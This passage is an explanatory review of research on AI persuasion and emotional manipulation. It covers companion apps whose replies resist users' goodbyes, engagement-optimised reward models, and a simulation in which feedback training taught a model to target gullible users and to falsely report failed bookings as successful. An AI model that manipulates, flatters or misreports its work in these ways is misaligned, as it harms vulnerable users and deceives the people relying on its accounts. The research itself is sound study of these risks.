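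In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion, and attacks on other groups with more. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is. The experiments didn't vary what the model was told about each person. Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalised manipulation to future work.

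### Changing opinions and getting signatures

Current models can persuade people better than experts can, even without a profile of the listener. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. The models still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did on a 100-point scale.

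The advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This isn't evidence that the models understood their listeners better than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, the models were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

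Facts seem to matter less when the aim is to make people act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had recent models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

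The second experiment compared eight strategies. Providing information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures added 23.7 points. It let the model choose among emotional appeals, anticipated regret, small commitments that grow, and other techniques. This is the clearest sign in these trials that general knowledge of human psychology can add something to good arguments.

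It's less clear that the techniques exploited anyone. The effect on signing was mostly among people who already supported the cause, so the model may mainly have helped them act on their own views. Signing a petition also takes little effort, and the researchers paid people to take part.

In the first experiment, the effect on opinions had almost no correlation (0.05) with the effect on signing across 15 combinations of model and instructions. So although personal details added little to opinion change in the 2025 trials, they could add more, or nothing, when the aim is a signature or a purchase.

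### Warnings and training

A short warning can make a language model much less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some people that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced belief change by 48%, with a confidence interval from 37% to 59%. It didn't significantly reduce their general trust in generative AI.

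A smaller change in belief isn't always an improvement. In the tram example, someone who becomes suspicious of every figure may also reject the correct cost. An ideal warning would weaken misleading arguments more than accurate ones, and the overall reduction doesn't show whether this one did.

Knowing that the persuader is a machine may offer little protection. People recognised GPT-4 in about three-quarters of Salvi and colleagues' debates, and those who thought they were debating an AI tended to agree with it more. They may have been more willing to concede to a machine, or suspected a machine because the arguments were good. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive after learning about the sensors, but their opinions moved about as far as before. The lower ratings could reflect fatigue, since the disclosure always came halfway through.

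In negotiation, a program's displays of anger had less effect when people were told it was a program. Disclosure has less effect on arguments, perhaps because a fact about a tram line, for example, is equally relevant whoever supplies it.

Training is another possible defence. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes exposing people to weakened examples of AI manipulation, as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened pathogen. The proposal draws on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. A later review of experiments found that the protection extends to arguments the training didn't cover. In one field experiment, about 5.4 million YouTube users saw 90-second videos about manipulation techniques such as emotional language and scapegoating.

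That evidence doesn't come from conversations with AI systems. Learning to recognise emotional language would also do little against a model that produces 25 plausible claims in neutral language, several of them false. People would have to check the claims, which takes much longer than generating them.

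## Systems in public use: what has been observed

In a persuasion trial, the researchers decide the model's goal and what information it is given about the listener. Outsiders studying a commercial product don't know either of these, so they can only send messages, record the replies and judge whether those replies serve the company at the user's expense. Companion apps are useful to study because they offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners and mostly earn money when people keep using them. Some of these apps use people's feelings to hold their attention, but there is little evidence that they tailor which feelings they use to each person.

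### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked for replies that try to stop users from leaving after they say goodbye in six popular apps. Such replies are easy to recognise because the user has already announced a decision to leave. GPT-4o played the user. After four exchanges with a chatbot, it sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", chosen at random from a list, and the researchers recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, each time with a new account or a fresh conversation.

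Two of the researchers read the replies, defined six kinds of emotional manipulation and then sorted all 1,200 replies, agreeing almost every time. In about a third of the manipulative replies, the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it pleaded that leaving would hurt it, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back.

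The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The average across these five apps was 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, and the researchers had expected it to differ. Including Flourish would lower the average to 31%.

Apps get this opportunity only when people say goodbye, which happened in 12% to 23% of conversations across three sets of real chats with Flourish and other bots. People said goodbye more often in longer conversations.

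### How people respond

De Freitas and colleagues built their own chatbot with GPT-4 to measure the effect on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to it for 15 minutes and then said goodbye when the researchers told them to. The chatbot answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and people could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies in an imaginary conversation and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

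| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

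The study reports that manipulation increased messages up to 14 times, but from a baseline close to zero. The manipulative message kept people for 82 more seconds, in which they wrote about 15 more words. It also promised information that people could get only by replying, while the neutral goodbye gave them nothing to ask about. Participants left because they were instructed to, so they may have been easier to delay than people with a pressing reason to leave.

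In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hook made participants more curious but did not make the conversation more enjoyable, so enjoyment does not explain why they stayed. The hook worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so it does not depend on a relationship with the person or any knowledge of them.

For all five manipulative replies, anger also statistically explained some of the increase in messages and words, though not in time. Some people wrote back to tell the chatbot off ("You can't stop me"). This is closer to a program gaining from anger it has provoked than anything in the laboratory work on emotion, although the gain was only a few more words from irritated users. People rated their anger only after the conversation had ended, so the ratings can't establish that the anger came first.

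Grabbing, pleading and demanding an answer made people significantly more inclined to quit, but the hook did not. De Freitas said in an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that people are bad at detecting this kind of manipulation. Yet participants in the quitting experiment rated the hook as significantly more manipulative than the neutral reply, so they seem to have noticed it to some extent without holding it against the app. A company that kept whichever replies increased use without increasing cancellations could therefore end up with the hook, even if nobody there wanted to manipulate anyone.

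### How a system can learn this unintentionally

At least one companion company has selected replies in roughly this way. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai's developers trained a reward model on signs of engagement in users' conversations and used it to reject low-scoring replies. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer, and the company reports that over 30% more users came back. But Chai later had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that produced any, so training for engagement doesn't by itself predict how often an app will use them.

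Models can also be trained to win user approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played users who talked to it and rated its replies. The researchers then retrained it to produce more replies like those that earned a thumbs-up, and repeated the cycle several times.

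In one setting, simulated users asked a chatbot therapist about a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs. Most approved of sound advice, but the rest, whom the researchers call "gameable", approved when the chatbot encouraged the wish. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users and still gave the others sound advice.

Suppose that out of 1,000 users, 980 reward only good advice and 20 reward only encouragement. A chatbot that always gives good advice pleases 980, one that always encourages pleases 20, and one that can tell the two groups apart pleases all 1,000. Nobody instructed the model to identify gullible people, but doing so raised its score. It identified them from users' descriptions of themselves, even when those descriptions did not state that the person was gullible.

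The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples barely reduced the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in one it led to subtler manipulation. A booking assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped doing this but tried to talk customers out of travelling instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often failed to detect problems in the trained models. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained models scored the same as the original model.

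No real person took part, and the researchers designed the gameable users to reward bad advice, so the study shows that this kind of training can produce targeting, but it doesn't show that any product targets people. A milder version of the problem reached the public five months later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Trial users had liked it, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release. OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days. It thinks the ratings contributed along with other changes, and it doesn't report that the model singled out vulnerable people.

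Evidence from another product suggests the incentive is real. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort people's beliefs, make their moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received a thumbs-up more often than average. Training on such ratings alone would therefore tend to reinforce the behaviour behind those signs. However, people who rate conversations may not be typical, and each rating covers the whole conversation, not just the troubling part.

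### Programs that bargain with suppliers

Companies also use AI to negotiate with their suppliers. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as users. Most of the published results come from the companies selling or using the software.

The chief executive of Pactum, one of the sellers, told Fortune (2021) that Walmart had gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability from each deal the company's software negotiated. ProcureCon Supply Chain, a trade conference, repeats a Harvard Business Review account of a three-month pilot at Walmart Canada, in which the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers against a target of 20%. Pactum now claims on its website to have more than 50 large customers, and reports that one of them, Honeywell, improved its payment terms by 10% over 2,500 negotiations. It also claims that 82% of suppliers in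 a Walmart campaign preferred its software to a human negotiator.

None of these figures compares the software with a person negotiating the same contracts. Pactum's main market is contracts too small for a buyer's staff to spend much time on, so without the software, most might not be negotiated. Some of the gain could come simply from asking for better terms. A small supplier may also concede because it depends on Walmart's business, not because the software has any insight into its mistakes or feelings. The same dependence may have influenced the suppliers who said they preferred the software.

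The companies say their software models the other side to some extent. Pactum's software examines a buyer's payment terms with all its suppliers to find ones that could change, and is supposed to consider each supplier's cash flow. This modelling is closer to estimating a supplier's reservation price than to predicting its errors. Chain Store Age reported that Pactum's analysts begin by mapping a "value function" for each set of negotiations, which seems to mean working out what the possible terms are worth.

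The strongest hint that a system learned about an individual opponent comes from Maersk. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics, reports that Maersk's system got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier. The system may have learned how much that supplier would concede, but larger orders or a falling market could also explain the better prices. A human expert approves Maersk's final agreements, while Walmart lets its software settle terms for some cheap, frequently purchased goods without human approval.

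### What the law forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans three practices directly related to exploiting people's errors and feelings. The bans took effect on February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The law firm Freshfields notes that they apply both to companies that provide AI systems and to companies that use them.

The first ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. To be illegal, a technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Because an effect is enough, a regulator doesn't have to prove the company's intent, although the word "purposefully" makes this arguable.

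The second ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, with similar conditions about distortion and harm. The ban doesn't mention gullibility, so a chatbot like the one in Williams and colleagues' simulations might fall outside it unless its targets were also, for example, elderly or poor.

The third bans systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Lewis Silkin (2025), another law firm, points out that the ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions. It therefore doesn't cover an employer's chatbot that detects frustration from the wording of a message. It also doesn't cover a shop's camera that reads customers' faces, though other laws may apply. The ban applies regardless of how accurate the system is, which matters because facial expressions are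 an unreliable guide to feelings.

De Freitas and colleagues argue that manipulative goodbyes fit the Act's description of manipulation. The Act's condition of significant harm is harder to meet, since 82 extra seconds of chat hardly qualifies. A companion that regularly kept a dependent user awake at night would be a stronger case.

Authorities have to assess each case on its facts, and the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines aren't binding. The Act's exceptions, such as for national security, also apply to these bans, according to DLA Piper (2025). Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's turnover. It is unclear whether any authority has imposed one for manipulation or emotion recognition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a practice Article 5 allows can still break other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules.

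Karpas reports that most US state bills on chatbots focus on telling users that they are talking to a machine. Such disclosure would not have prevented the effects De Freitas and colleagues measured, because their participants already knew.

### Intent, individual models and harm

Flourish showed no sign of pressuring users to stay, which suggests that a companion app can let people leave freely, but this doesn't prove that the other companies meant to stop them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, De Freitas and colleagues talked to randomly chosen popular characters. Users create many of the characters on such platforms, so a clingy reply may reflect the personality that a character's author wrote.

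*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) is based on interviews with 16 young adults who had been in relationships with AI companions. The researchers approached some of them because of public posts about the experience. The worst case was a companion that threatened to kill itself when a woman tried to break up with it. Another user had based the character on a figure from a book who had a mental illness, so the threat is weak evidence of a plan to retain customers, although the company still offered the character to the public.

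For this reason, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, defined manipulative design as any interface that steers people's choices or distorts the information they get in a way that benefits the designer and harms the user, whether or not the designer intended it. They worked through five companion apps from sign-up to cancelling a subscription and found many such features in all of them. Outside auditors can apply this definition without seeing the company's records or knowing its motives.

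Outsiders also have trouble detecting whether an app models its individual user. De Freitas and colleagues started every conversation afresh, so the apps had almost no information from which to build such a model. Long-term users do report that companions use what they have learned about them. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants visited her boyfriend's city, her companion sent notifications asking why she wasn't with it instead. This suggests that the companion remembered her boyfriend, but doesn't show that it predicted jealousy would bring her back.

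In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 47,000 messages from conversations with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika to look for differences in how chatbots treat different people. They estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each kind of reply when a user expressed distress, asked for help or stated a belief. GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions of people with higher scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Replika gave more advice to people who were strongly attached to it. Chu and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory and acknowledge that transcripts can't show what a company trained its system to do. The groups may also have written different things, which would lead to different replies even if the chatbots weren't modelling the person. An auditor could test for such modelling by creating pairs of accounts that send the same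 messages except for a few signs of dependence, then saying goodbye from both and comparing the replies.

Harm is the hardest to establish. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the person or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to start a romance. It is also unclear what to compare a companion with. Human friends also say "You're leaving already?", and De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that companions reduce loneliness. A fair comparison would randomly assign some users of the same app to receive a plain goodbye for several months, then measure everyone's sleep, spending and loneliness. Chai's developers have already run large randomised tests,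 but they report only conversation length and retention.
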